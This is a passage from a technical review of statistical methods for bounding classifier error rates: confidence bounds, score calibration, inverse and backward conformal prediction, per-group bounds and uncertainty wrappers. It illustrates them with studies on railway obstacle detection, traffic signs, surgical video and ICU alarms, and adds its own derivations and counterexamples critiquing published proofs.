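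Their results again show how much the choice of bound matters for strict targets. They tested seven models on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, and split the data at random 100 times. For Qwen2.5-14B and a 5% target, the Hoeffding bound found no usable threshold on any split. Clopper–Pearson found one on every split, and the model answered 62% of the questions with an error rate of 4.0%. At a 10% target, the model answered 97.0% of the questions with the Hoeffding bound and 99.9% with Clopper–Pearson.

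The same experiments show a limit of any confidence guarantee. On a set of common-sense questions, no threshold for the weaker model Vicuna-13B passed the 5% target in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, the average error rate among accepted answers was 5.5%, above the target. This need not contradict the theory, because the guarantee limits unsafe approvals as a share of all assessments, including those that approve nothing. Most approvals can still be wrong. If every available threshold is slightly unsafe, approvals will be rare, and all of them will be mistakes. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a system that passes only after many failed attempts.

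### Obstacle detection for trains

Driverless freight trains on open track need a classifier that recognises obstacles. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, start from a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour. They assume, from published reports, that a single image-processing channel misses about 4% of obstacles. Two channels form a module, which reports an obstacle if either channel sees one. If the channels fail independently, the module misses 0.04², or 0.16%. Three modules feed a voter that brakes the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. With an obstacle or degraded images every 12 hours on average, the rate of dangerous misses is

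0.0016³/12 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 300 times lower than the limit.

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many test images would be needed to confirm a miss rate of about 4% for one network. At 99.9% confidence, a margin of 0.1 percentage points requires 367,702 images, and a margin of one point requires only about 3,800. The calculation uses a normal approximation, which is accurate here because the larger test would contain nearly 15,000 misses. The approximation would be unsafe for a network that made no errors on n test images, because the paper's formula would give an upper bound of 1/(2n), while the exact bound is 6.9/n.

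Peleska and colleagues see the crucial problem as whether the images are independent, because pictures that look different to a person may be nearly the same to the network. They propose to analyse the network mathematically, group the images that it processes alike, and keep testing until every known group has appeared. No public collection of real railway obstacles existed, so they illustrated the method with invented numbers. Five batches of 90,000 images, with a miss rate of 2.0%, gave an upper bound of about 2.1% at 99.9% confidence. An ordinary binomial bound on the same 450,000 images would be just as low, but the grouping adds evidence that the test exercised all the relevant parts of the network.

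The weakest part of the argument for the whole train is the assumption that the six channels are independent. If they were, each could miss 10% of obstacles and the train would still meet the limit, so measuring one channel's miss rate to within 0.1 percentage points adds little. But if all six miss the same obstacle in more than about 1.2 encounters per million, the train exceeds the limit however good each channel is. By the rule of three, ruling out a joint miss rate above that level at 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether two channels rely on the same pixels. Such a test can reveal strong dependence but can hardly exclude a shared failure that occurs once in a million encounters.

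### What the bound assumes

The binomial calculation assumes that the test cases are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, and that their labels are correct.

The formula treats all n cases as independent, so the bound is too low if they are dependent. Suppose a car's classifier makes no errors on 3,000 images from 30 journeys. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.1%. If errors affect whole journeys, for example because of a dirty lens, the test effectively contains 30 cases, and the bound is 9.5%. An assessor who doesn't know how strongly errors cluster can count journeys or patients instead of images, and accept a much higher bound.

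If the test cases are unrepresentative, the bound is valid only for the population they came from. Zhou and Wang measured this effect by choosing thresholds on three simulated groups and testing them on three others. At targets of 10% and 20%, the Clopper–Pearson rule exceeded its target in 27% and 30% of trials, respectively, compared with at most 1% when all the groups appeared in both sets. In the real data, a few difficult groups caused most of the failures. With a 20% target, the image detector never exceeded the target when the new data included images from at most one of the three hardest generators, and always exceeded it when the data included images from all three.

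Bounding the error rate separately for each situation offers some protection against differences between the test set and deployment. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, compute Clopper–Pearson intervals for each state of a system such as a taxiing aircraft. These intervals remain valid if the aircraft encounters the states in different proportions than in the test set, but not if the error rate within a state changes.

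Random labelling mistakes usually raise the observed error rate and the bound with it, so the bound remains safe but becomes less useful. Unrecorded classifier errors lower both. If the records reveal only a third of the classifier's mistakes, 3,000 cases without a recorded error support an upper bound of 0.3% rather than 0.1%. To make this adjustment, the assessor needs a cautious estimate of the share of mistakes that the records reveal.

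## Can a classifier's own confidence scores yield a conservative estimate?

A Clopper–Pearson bound needs a label for every case it counts. An operator can instead average one minus the classifier's confidence score, r(X), over any inputs, labelled or not:

α̂ = (1/m) · Σ (1 − r(Xⱼ)), summed over m inputs.

If a classifier's confidence score is 0.95 on half of its inputs and 0.65 on the other half, its estimated error rate is 20%. If 80% of next month's inputs have the lower score, the estimate rises to 29%, even before any of those inputs are labelled.

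The estimate is right on average if the scores are calibrated. Among inputs with a calibrated score of p, a share 1 − p are errors, so the average of 1 − p over all inputs is R. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves this for classifiers that monitor AI systems for unsafe content, taking each type of verdict separately. The proof applies only while the scores remain calibrated to the current inputs. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derive confidence intervals for the averaged estimate. In their simulations with binary classifiers, this estimate often beat more complex ones, but the best estimator depended heavily on the case.

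Raw confidence scores are often too high, so a developer usually has to adjust them before averaging them. The adjustment requires a labelled calibration set, but the inputs whose scores are averaged need no labels.

### Four ways to calibrate a score

A neural network computes a number called a logit for each category. It converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number T. For logits of 4, 2 and 0, setting T = 2 lowers the top category's probability from 87% to 67%. The developer chooses the T that makes the correct labels in the calibration set most probable overall, by minimising the average negative logarithm of their probabilities. The order of the categories stays the same, so the classifier's labels do not change.

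The other three methods are easiest to describe for a yes-or-no question. *Combining Priors with Experience* (2024) notes that a problem with many categories becomes a yes-or-no question if the developer asks only whether the chosen label is right.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces a logit z with the probability 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)). When there are only two categories, temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0, so it can move scores towards or away from 50% but not across it. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) audited classifiers that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. It found that temperature scaling failed on groups of decision trees whose training gave extra weight to one category, which had pushed their scores towards two extremes. The inability to move scores across 50% may help to explain this failure. Isotonic regression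 worked best on four of the five models.

Histogram binning groups the calibration cases into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the classifier's accuracy on the calibration cases in that bin. If 200 calibration cases have scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and the classifier got 150 of them right, any new input with a score in that range is given a score of 0.75 instead.

Isotonic regression sets the bins from the data. It sorts the calibration cases from lowest score to highest and puts each in its own bin, with the value 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wherever a bin has a lower value than the one before it, the method merges the two and averages over all their cases, until the values never fall. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, describes isotonic regression as arguably the most widely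 adopted technique that assumes no particular formula for the correction.

### Why calibration aims at a gap of zero

All four methods minimise a loss that penalises scores for being too low as well as too high, so none of them adds a safety margin. If the developer uses Platt scaling, binning or isotonic regression to estimate the probability that the chosen label is right, the average calibrated score exactly equals the share of right answers in the calibration set. The average of α̂ over that set is therefore the observed error rate.

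On new inputs from the same population, α̂ stays close to that count and has about the same random error. With 2,000 calibration cases and R = 15%, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, and roughly half of calibrations give an estimate below R. Calibration can remove systematic overconfidence, but the resulting estimate is conservative only about as often as one from a plain count of errors.

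In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that correcting a network's confidence scores in the same way for every category leaves it too confident about common categories and too doubtful about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate parameter for each category and combines several kinds of confidence score. In 6,572 test settings, it reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification tasks. But the fitting minimises the gap between estimated and measured performance whether the estimate is too high or too low, so it does not aim for a conservative estimate.

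### Adding a margin to calibrated scores

A developer who wants a conservative estimate can put a confidence bound on each bin. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) does this for the chance that a perception system detects an object. It replaces the observed rate in each bin with a Clopper–Pearson interval and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of bins.

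Bounding the error rate separately in each confidence bin protects against a change in the mix of scores, but it raises the estimate considerably. Suppose a calibration set has ten bins of 200 cases, with 20 errors in each. With one-sided bounds and 95% confidence overall, the upper bound for each bin is about 16.7%, and so is the estimate for any mixture of the bins. A single bound on all 200 errors in 2,000 cases is 11.2%, which is 5.5 points lower. The separate bounds are worth using only if the operator expects the mix of scores to change.

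Venn–Abers calibration offers a smaller margin. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) explains that it runs isotonic regression twice for each new input, once with the input added to the calibration set as a negative case and once with it added as a positive case. If "positive" means that the classifier's label is right, the two runs give a lower probability p₀ and an upper probability p₁ that the label is right.

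The average of 1 − p₀ is a conservative estimate in the weakest of the three senses. If isotonic regression is run with the new input and its true outcome included, the input's expected score equals the probability of a right answer. This holds because the regression preserves averages and the new input is no different from the calibration cases. The score p₀ comes from a run that treats the answer as wrong, which can lower the score but not raise it. The expected value of 1 − p₀ is therefore at least R.

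If all the raw scores are equal, 1 − p₀ becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1), the estimate from the first section that counts one extra case as an error. The guarantee for the interval from p₀ to p₁ concerns averages and does not cover each input, though *Classifier Calibration at Scale* describes the interval as guaranteed to contain the true probability. Developers often merge p₀ and p₁ into one number between them, which loses the margin that 1 − p₀ provides.

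### Conformal prediction in reverse

Ghandwani and colleagues proposed another way to turn scores into an estimated error rate. It uses conformal prediction, which normally works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, list the categories from most to least probable and add up their probabilities until the correct label is reached. The total is the calibration score. If a classifier gives cat 0.6, dog 0.3 and fox 0.1, and the animal is a dog, the score is 0.9.
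2. Choose a miss rate α and find the threshold q, which is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n calibration scores. With 99 cases and α = 10%, it is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new input, compute the same total for every label and keep the labels whose total is at most q.

The method assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new input's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds q with probability at most α. The set of labels therefore misses the correct one with probability at most α.

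Inverse conformal prediction (InvCP) starts from the set and looks for the miss rate. An ordinary classifier outputs a set of one label. InvCP finds the smallest conformal set that contains this label and takes its miss rate as the estimate for that input. The threshold q must be at least as high as the classifier's top score, the probability of its chosen label. This leads to a simple count:

α(X) = (number of calibration scores at or above the top score of X)/(n + 1).

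The overall estimate α̂ is the average of α(X) over a set of inputs, which do not need labels. Ghandwani and colleagues emphasise that the method works with any model that outputs probabilities and does not require optimisation or choosing bins.

### The 2024 comparison

Ghandwani and colleagues compared InvCP with raw softmax scores, Platt scaling (which they describe in its single-temperature version), histogram binning and isotonic regression. They used tree-based models, such as random forests and XGBoost, and neural networks, such as ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. They trained the tree-based models only on the three smaller datasets. They randomly split the labelled images 100 times, each time putting a fifth into the calibration set and the rest into the test set. The table gives the results for the classifiers' single most probable label.

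| Dataset | Calibration and test images | Most accurate methods | Results for InvCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 and 8,000 | InvCP for tree models, other methods for networks | Conservative throughout |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 and 8,000 | Mixed, with raw scores best for two VGG networks | Slightly better than Platt scaling for networks |
| Flowers102 | 1,225 and 4,905 | InvCP for AdaBoost, random forest and VGG | Good overall, weaker for LightGBM |
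| ImageNet | 10,000 and 40,000 | Binning for three networks, raw scores for VGG11 | Conservative but inaccurate |
| Places365 | 7,300 and 29,200 | Binning for two ResNets, raw scores for AlexNet | Conservative and better than Platt scaling |

No method was best in every case. Ghandwani and colleagues found that only InvCP was always conservative. Histogram binning was conservative for most models on CIFAR-100. On the two largest datasets, it was conservative for the networks where it was most accurate. Isotonic regression was often accurate, but its estimates were usually too low.

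If isotonic regression only reproduced the error count of the calibration set, its average gap over 100 splits should be close to zero, not clearly negative. The gaps may be negative because Ghandwani and colleagues extended the yes-or-no methods by calibrating each category against all the others. With 100 categories and 2,000 calibration images, each correction relies on about 20 positive examples. Choosing the category with the highest corrected score then favours categories whose scores are too high by chance.

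They also tested whether the correct label was among the five most probable. Raw scores already worked well for most of the networks. For tree-based models on CIFAR-100, raw scores were unreliable. Histogram binning, which had done well for single labels, was inaccurate for these models, but InvCP and isotonic regression were accurate.

The size of the calibration set had little effect on the gaps for InvCP and Platt scaling but mattered much more for other methods. On Places365, isotonic regression was only half as accurate with 2,500 calibration images as with 7,500. Histogram binning stopped being conservative when the calibration set was small, and isotonic regression's estimates remained too low even when the set was large. Increasing the number of bins from two to eight greatly improved accuracy, but further increases had little effect.

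No independent replication seems to have appeared since. The audit of telephone customers also favoured isotonic regression, but it used unsigned measures of calibration, which cannot test the finding that the method understates risk.

### The floor in the published algorithm

The published version of InvCP for single labels has a serious defect, which a short derivation makes clear. The derivation is not in the paper. Let t be the top score of a new input, tᵢ the top score of calibration case i, and sᵢ that case's calibration score. The sum that makes up sᵢ begins with the most probable category, so sᵢ is never smaller than tᵢ. If the new input and the calibration cases come from the same population, tᵢ is at least as large as t with a probability of at least one half, by symmetry. On average, then, at least half of the n calibration scores are at or above t, and

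E[α̂] ≥ n/(2(n + 1)).

With 2,000 calibration cases, the expected estimate is at least 49.98%, however good the classifier is. A classifier that never makes a mistake has sᵢ = tᵢ for every case, and InvCP estimates its error rate at about 50%. If it also assigns a probability of 100% to every label it predicts, all the scores are tied and the estimate is almost 100%.

This happens because InvCP counts confident correct answers as misses. Suppose a new input has a top score of 0.6, which becomes the threshold. If the classifier labelled a calibration image correctly with a score of 0.95, that score is above the threshold, so the image's conformal set is empty and counts as a miss. Conformal prediction permits empty sets because it only has to achieve the correct miss rate overall. An ordinary classifier always outputs a label, so its error rate can be far lower than the miss rate.

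A different calibration score would not help. Ghandwani and colleagues also tried one minus the probability of the correct label, but it gave worse results. The same floor applies to that score and to any other that is lowest for the classifier's chosen label. The floor does not apply to sets of five labels, because the correct label can rank above fifth, and its score can then be lower than the total for the set.

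If ties are rare, the expected estimate also has an upper limit of 50% + R, where R is the classifier's error rate. This is because the expected estimate would be 50% without errors, and a calibration score can exceed its case's top score only if the classifier's label was wrong. For a classifier with a 15% error rate, the average estimate is therefore between 50% and 65%, which is 35 to 50 percentage points too high.

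The floor agrees with most of the published results, as a comparison with the networks' error rates shows.

| Dataset | Error rates of the networks | Smallest possible average gap for InvCP | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 56% to 69% | No minimum above zero | Good |
| CIFAR-100 | 49% to 56% | At most 1 point | Comparable to the best methods |
| Places365 | 46% to 53% | At most 4 points | Better than Platt scaling |
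| ImageNet | 23% to 31% | 19 to 27 points | Inaccurate, too high |
| CIFAR-10 | 12% to 15% | 35 to 38 points | Much better than raw scores |

The derivation suggests that InvCP is too conservative when the error rate is low. Ghandwani and colleagues, who call for a theoretical study, suggest that it may be too conservative for datasets with many categories. But Places365 has 365 categories, and InvCP did fairly well there because the networks were wrong about half the time. The size of the calibration set hardly mattered because the floor, n/(2(n + 1)), is already 49.5% with 100 cases.

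The CIFAR-10 result for neural networks does not fit the printed algorithm. Ghandwani and colleagues report that InvCP was not the most accurate method there but performed substantially better than the raw scores. The printed algorithm would overstate the error rate by at least 35 points on average. The networks were right about 85% of the time, so overconfident raw scores could understate the error rate by about 15 points at most, because an estimate cannot fall below zero. To be worse than InvCP, the raw scores would have to overstate the error rate by more than 35 points, which would mean an average confidence of about 50%. More likely, the code behind the experiments differed from the printed algorithm or the description of the CIFAR-10 result is wrong, and only the code could settle which.

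The derivation also supplies part of the proof that Ghandwani and colleagues lacked. InvCP is conservative on average for any classifier with an error rate below about 50%, but only in the sense that a constant estimate of 50% would be. Above that error rate, the construction does not prevent it from understating the risk. With 300 errors in 2,000 calibration cases, the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound is 16.4%, while the printed InvCP algorithm would typically give 50% or more from the same labels.

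### The regression method behind it

InvCP adapts an earlier method for regression, in which a user specifies the largest tolerable error in the predicted number. In *JAWS*, Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) give the example of a drug or radiation dose that must be within 10% of the ideal one. Conformal prediction can produce an interval that contains the ideal dose 90% of the time, but an interval wider than the tolerance doesn't show that the dose is safe. They therefore look for the largest conformal interval that fits inside the tolerated range and use its miss rate as an upper bound on the probability of an intolerable error.

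Prinster and colleagues' theorem uses the miss rate computed for the particular input. But conformal prediction guarantees a success rate only on average over inputs and calibration sets, and the computed miss rate varies with both. Singh and colleagues identified this mistake. They also noted that Prinster and colleagues had tested only whether the estimates ranked risky predictions above safe ones. Estimates can rank predictions perfectly and still all be far too low.

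Singh and colleagues replaced the individual miss rate with its average α_I over inputs and calibration sets. By their theorem, the true failure rate is at most α_I for split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. The limit is 2α_I for the jackknife+ version, which retrains the model with one case left out at a time. In simulations with four kinds of model and datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases, the average estimate was conservative for every combination. Most of these tests used a fixed tolerance of 10.

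The proof has two steps. First, the tolerated range contains the conformal interval, so the true value lies in the range at least as often as in the interval. Second, the interval with miss rate α_I contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α_I, by the conformal guarantee. But this guarantee requires a miss rate fixed in advance, and the first step requires an interval computed for the particular input. An interval based on the average miss rate can extend beyond the tolerated range for some inputs, and the argument then fails.

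A new counterexample, simple enough to check by hand, confirms that the theorem is false in general. Suppose that half of the inputs always have an error of 2 and a tolerance of 1, and that the others have an error of 0 and a tolerance of 3. The model fails on every input in the first half and on none in the second, so the true failure rate is 50%. For split conformal prediction, the miss rate for an input is

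(number of calibration errors above its tolerance + 1)/(n + 1).

About half of the calibration errors are above 1, so inputs in the first half get an estimated miss rate of about one half. No calibration error is above 3, so inputs in the second half get 1/(n + 1), which is nearly zero. The average estimate is (n/4 + 1)/(n + 1), which is 26% for n = 100 and approaches 25% as n grows. This is about half the true rate, and more data moves the estimate slightly further from it.

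The method compares each input's tolerance with the errors of other inputs, as if errors and tolerances were unrelated. Its estimate is too low if large errors tend to occur where the tolerance is small. This combination is plausible, because a task may have a strict tolerance for the same reason that it is difficult. Singh and colleagues also tried a tolerance that varies between inputs, set at 17.5% of the predicted value, and report results similar to those for a fixed tolerance. The counterexample doesn't contradict these results, but it means that they are not guaranteed.

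A constant tolerance avoids the problem. Every input then has the same estimated miss rate, (K + 1)/(n + 1), where K is the number of calibration errors above the tolerance. This estimate again adds one failure to the count, so it is conservative on average. The supplement to the paper by Singh and colleagues omits the added failure from its formula for this case, which gives K/(n + 1). The mean of K/(n + 1) is slightly below R, for example 4.95% when R = 5% and n = 100.

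The argument also requires unweighted split conformal prediction. If the method weights calibration cases to allow for a change in the inputs, or uses the jackknife+, the miss rate can again vary from one input to the next. If the tolerance varies between inputs, a developer can divide each error by that input's tolerance before ranking the errors. The limit then becomes 1 for every input, and K is the number of calibration cases whose errors exceeded their tolerances. In the counterexample, this gives an estimate of just over 50%.

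The same gap reappears in the proof in *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment*, where Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu (2025) use the inverted method to bound the probability that a chosen decision, such as an investment plan, will turn out not to be the best one. They recognise that the miss rate is random, but argue that its value gives no information about how the new case ranks among the calibration cases. The counterexample contradicts this, because in it a miss rate near one half identifies an input with a large error. Their method measures the distance from a predicted outcome to the nearest outcome at which another decision would be better. This distance acts as a tolerance that varies between inputs, so the counterexample applies to their theorem too.

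### Choosing the miss rate after seeing the data

The conformal guarantee is sound if the developer fixes the miss rate in advance. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find a region of inputs where "safe" is the only label in the conformal set. The probability that an input lies in this region and is actually unsafe is at most the chosen level ε. The share of unsafe inputs within the region can be higher than ε. If the region contains 10% of all inputs and ε is 5%, up to half of the inputs in it could be unsafe.

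Inverted methods instead compute the miss rate from the data. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that standard conformal prediction offers no guarantee in this case, but that a version based on e-values does. An e-value is a non-negative random quantity with a mean of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. One suitable e-value is the score of the new input's correct label divided by the average of that score and all the calibration scores. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses e-values to build fixed-size sets whose miss rate depends on the data.

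Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, developed this into a method for estimating the miss rate. The user decides how many labels the set may contain, and the method finds the lowest miss rate that permits a set of that size. For a single label and a large calibration set, this is roughly

α(X) = average loss on the correct labels/loss on the second most probable label,

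where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to a label. If the average loss is 0.3 and the second most probable label has a probability of 1%, the miss rate is 0.3/4.6, or 6.5%. If that label has a probability of 20%, the miss rate is 19%. Unlike the miss rate in InvCP, this one can become small when the classifier is accurate and confident.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network that classified 91.1% of test images correctly. They used label sets of one to three labels and calibration sets of 100 to 5,000 images, with 200 runs for each combination. In every case, the label sets contained the correct label more often than the average miss rate implied. They estimated the average miss rate from the calibration set alone, by treating each calibration image in turn as the new input, and the estimate became more accurate as the calibration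 set grew.

The theory behind these results is slightly weaker than a full guarantee. E-values ensure that the ratio of the true miss probability to the stated miss rate is at most 1 on average. To conclude that the true miss rate is at most the average stated one, Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation that works if the stated rate varies little. Suppose half the inputs have a stated miss rate of 50% and always result in a miss, while the others have a stated rate near zero and never do. The ratios are 2 and 0, which meets the requirement because they average 1, but the true miss rate is 50% and the average stated rate is only 25%. An appendix to the paper gives a related guarantee that does not need the approximation.

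A classifier that always outputs one label does not need these methods. Gauthier and colleagues remark that if the prediction set has a constant size and the cases are independent, a developer can count how often the calibration labels fall outside the set and put a standard bound on that frequency. With one label per set, this count is the number of classification errors, and the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate has a stated confidence level, which neither InvCP nor ordinary calibration provides. Confidence scores become useful when the operator has unlabelled inputs whose mix of easy and difficult cases differs from the calibration set, because the count does not reflect that difference. The resulting estimate is reliable only if inputs with the same score still have the same error rate as in the calibration set.

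## Can an estimate be conservative in each situation and not only on average?

Suppose a car's image classifier is wrong on 0.5% of images taken in clear weather and 30% of those taken in fog, and that 2% of its images are taken in fog. Its true overall error rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.1%. A representative test of 10,000 images would produce about 109 errors, for which the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound (the exact binomial upper limit) is 1.3%. That bound is correct for all images taken together, but the error rate in fog is 23 times higher than the bound.

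The same test can give separate bounds for clear and foggy images. With 49 errors in 9,800 clear images and 60 in 200 foggy ones, the 95% upper bounds on the error rate are 0.63% and 36%. To compute them, the assessor must suspect beforehand that fog matters, record it for every image, and have enough foggy images for a useful bound.

### Errors that concentrate in one group

A threshold that controls the average error rate can still concentrate the errors in the hardest cases. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software that checks video of gallbladder operations to confirm, before the surgeon places the first clip, that the anatomy is clearly visible. Three experts rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was sufficient. In 27% of the training videos labelled insufficient, one expert had judged the view sufficient. Xiang and colleagues call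 these videos disputed.

They first set the threshold in the standard way, so that the software would wrongly confirm at most 10% of insufficient videos on average. On the test videos, it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed ones, or 21%. A better classifier would not necessarily help. Under a simple model of how the experts are chosen, Xiang and colleagues prove that the rule that confirms the largest number of sufficient videos at a given average error rate also wrongly confirms the largest number of disputed videos. Disputed videos look more like sufficient ones than other insufficient videos do, so an accurate classifier rates them as more likely to be sufficient.

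They then chose a threshold that had to pass a separate binomial test for each group, including the disputed videos. This threshold wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos, although the 95% upper bound on that rate is 15%. The share of sufficient videos confirmed on time fell from 35% to 10%. Nobody in the operating theatre can tell whether experts would dispute a video, but the method requires knowing this only for the calibration set.

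The choice of denominator can hide a risk too. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) limited the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. With a limit of 10%, the observed share was 6.8%. But the software silenced so many alarms overall that it silenced 690 of the 4,323 genuine ones, or 16%. A patient with a dangerous heart rhythm therefore faces a 16% risk that the alarm will be silenced, not a 6.8% risk.

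### Why no method can cover every input

Taken to its limit, this approach would give each input its own bound. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why that is impossible without assumptions about the data. When the prediction is a number, any method with a guarantee at every input must produce intervals of infinite average length, except at inputs that recur exactly.

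They also considered a weaker goal, a miss rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. All the misses could fall in one such group, so the obvious solution is to cut the overall miss rate to 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do meaningfully better if it must protect every possible group of at least that size. Useful guarantees are possible when the assessor names a limited collection of groups beforehand.

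The reason is easiest to see for a yes-or-no outcome such as "the classifier is wrong". Suppose one classifier has a 5% chance of error on every image, while a second always fails on 5% of images, scattered without any pattern, and never on the rest. If no image occurs twice, the two produce the same kind of data, so no method can tell them apart. For the second classifier, a valid bound on the chance of error must be 100% on every image where it fails. If the bound may be too low on at most 1% of all images, it must be 100% on at least four-fifths of the failing images. Because nothing distinguishes the failing images from the rest, it must also be 100% on at least four-fifths of all images.

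Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that the average width of such intervals has a lower limit that more data cannot reduce. This limit can disappear if inputs repeat. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), intervals can become narrow when the number of distinct inputs is much smaller than the square of the sample size. Photographs never meet this condition, but an assessor can meet it by grouping similar inputs, for example into a few dozen combinations of weather and distance. Each bound is then still an average within its group.

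### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach (2019), of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, introduced a method that finds such groups from data. Their "uncertainty wrapper" treats the classifier as a black box and ignores its confidence scores. Engineers build it as follows:

1. They list quality factors that might affect the error rate and that the system can measure in use, such as rain, darkness or distance.
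2. They run the classifier on training cases, record whether each label is right, and fit a decision tree. The tree splits the cases on one factor at a time, for example at a distance of 15 metres, until each final group, called a leaf, contains cases with similar error rates.
3. They pass fresh calibration cases, representative of the conditions of use, through the tree and count the errors in each leaf. The training cases would give rates that are too low in some leaves.
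4. They compute an upper bound for each leaf at a chosen confidence level.
5. In use, the wrapper measures the factors for each new input, follows the tree to a leaf and reports that leaf's bound.

A second component estimates the chance that the input lies outside the intended scope, for instance because the car has left the country the engineers built the system for. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes wrappers for blood-cell classifiers that use the measured intensities of cell markers and properties of the whole blood sample as factors.

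*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared uncertainty wrappers with conformal prediction, which outputs sets of labels. The wrapper gave the most reliable error estimates for single labels. For sets of labels, a combination of the two methods came closest to meeting its guarantee in each situation.

### The traffic-sign study

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) started from 1,307 series of photographs, each showing a German traffic sign as a car approached it. They digitally added rain, haze, dirt and other defects in realistic combinations. They kept 392 series for calibration and 392 for testing, and made 28 versions of each of these series with different defects.

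The classifier mislabelled 7.9% of single test images. Taking the most common label so far in each series reduced the error rate to 5.6%. The extended wrapper also used features of the series, such as the share of images that agreed with the current label. Each leaf held at least 200 calibration cases, and the bounds had 99.9% confidence. The lowest bound, 0.72%, applied to 65.9% of cases.

The real confidence is probably lower, because the calibration images show at most 392 separate approaches to a sign. If errors tended to affect all the images and versions of a series together, even 392 error-free series would support a bound no lower than 1.7%.

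### Splitting the Brier score

Groß and colleagues evaluated the wrapper with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated error probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct label). Lower scores are better. Suppose that group g contains a share w_g of the cases, all with the same stated error rate u_g, and has an observed rate e_g. If e is the overall observed rate, then

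Brier score = e(1 − e) − Σ w_g(e_g − e)² + Σ w_g(u_g − e_g)².

The first term depends only on the classifier. The second, resolution, rewards an estimator for separating easy cases from hard ones. The third, unreliability, penalises stated rates that differ from the observed ones. Unreliability treats overstatement and understatement alike, so Groß and colleagues also report overconfidence, the part of unreliability that comes from groups with u_g below e_g.

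The table compares ways of combining the estimates for successive images of one sign.

| Method | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfident part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Take the highest | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Take the lowest | 0.0481 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0010 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimates gives a better Brier score than taking the highest, but it assumes that errors on successive images are independent, when the same dirty lens may spoil all of them. Nearly all of the product's unreliability comes from understating the risk, equivalent to a root-mean-square shortfall of about 7.5 percentage points. An assessor who wants a conservative estimate would therefore choose the highest value, despite its worse Brier score. The extended wrapper was the best on every measure in the table.

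### The pedestrian study

A decision tree can give very different bounds to nearly identical cases, such as pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs tested five smoother alternatives, including random forests, which average many trees, in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022). They simulated pedestrians up to 25 metres from a car, in weather drawn from ten years of German records, and applied the object detector YOLOv3. They used about 1.2 million cases for training, 400,000 for calibration at 99.99% confidence and 400,000 for evaluation.

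The single tree had a Brier score of 0.122 and an overconfident part of only 0.0000007. The random forest had a slightly better Brier score, 0.119, but an overconfident part of 0.059. The other four methods were worse on both measures. Gerber and colleagues conclude that all the smoother methods are biased towards overconfidence.

That conclusion may be an artefact of how the score is split. A smooth method gives almost every case a slightly different estimate. If each distinct estimate forms its own group, most groups contain one case and have an observed error rate of 0% or 100%, so every error counts as overconfidence. Correct estimates of 30% that differed only in the tenth decimal place would have an overconfident part of 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.147. The published figures fit this explanation, because unreliability makes up nearly all of the Brier score for the two smoothest methods. Sorting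 the estimates into bins before splitting the score would show how much overconfidence remains. The result for the single tree is more trustworthy, because its leaves are large groups.

### How leaf size limits the bound

The number of calibration cases in a leaf limits how low its bound can be. For 200 cases without an error at 99.9% confidence, the bound is

1 − 0.001^(1/200) ≈ 3.4%.

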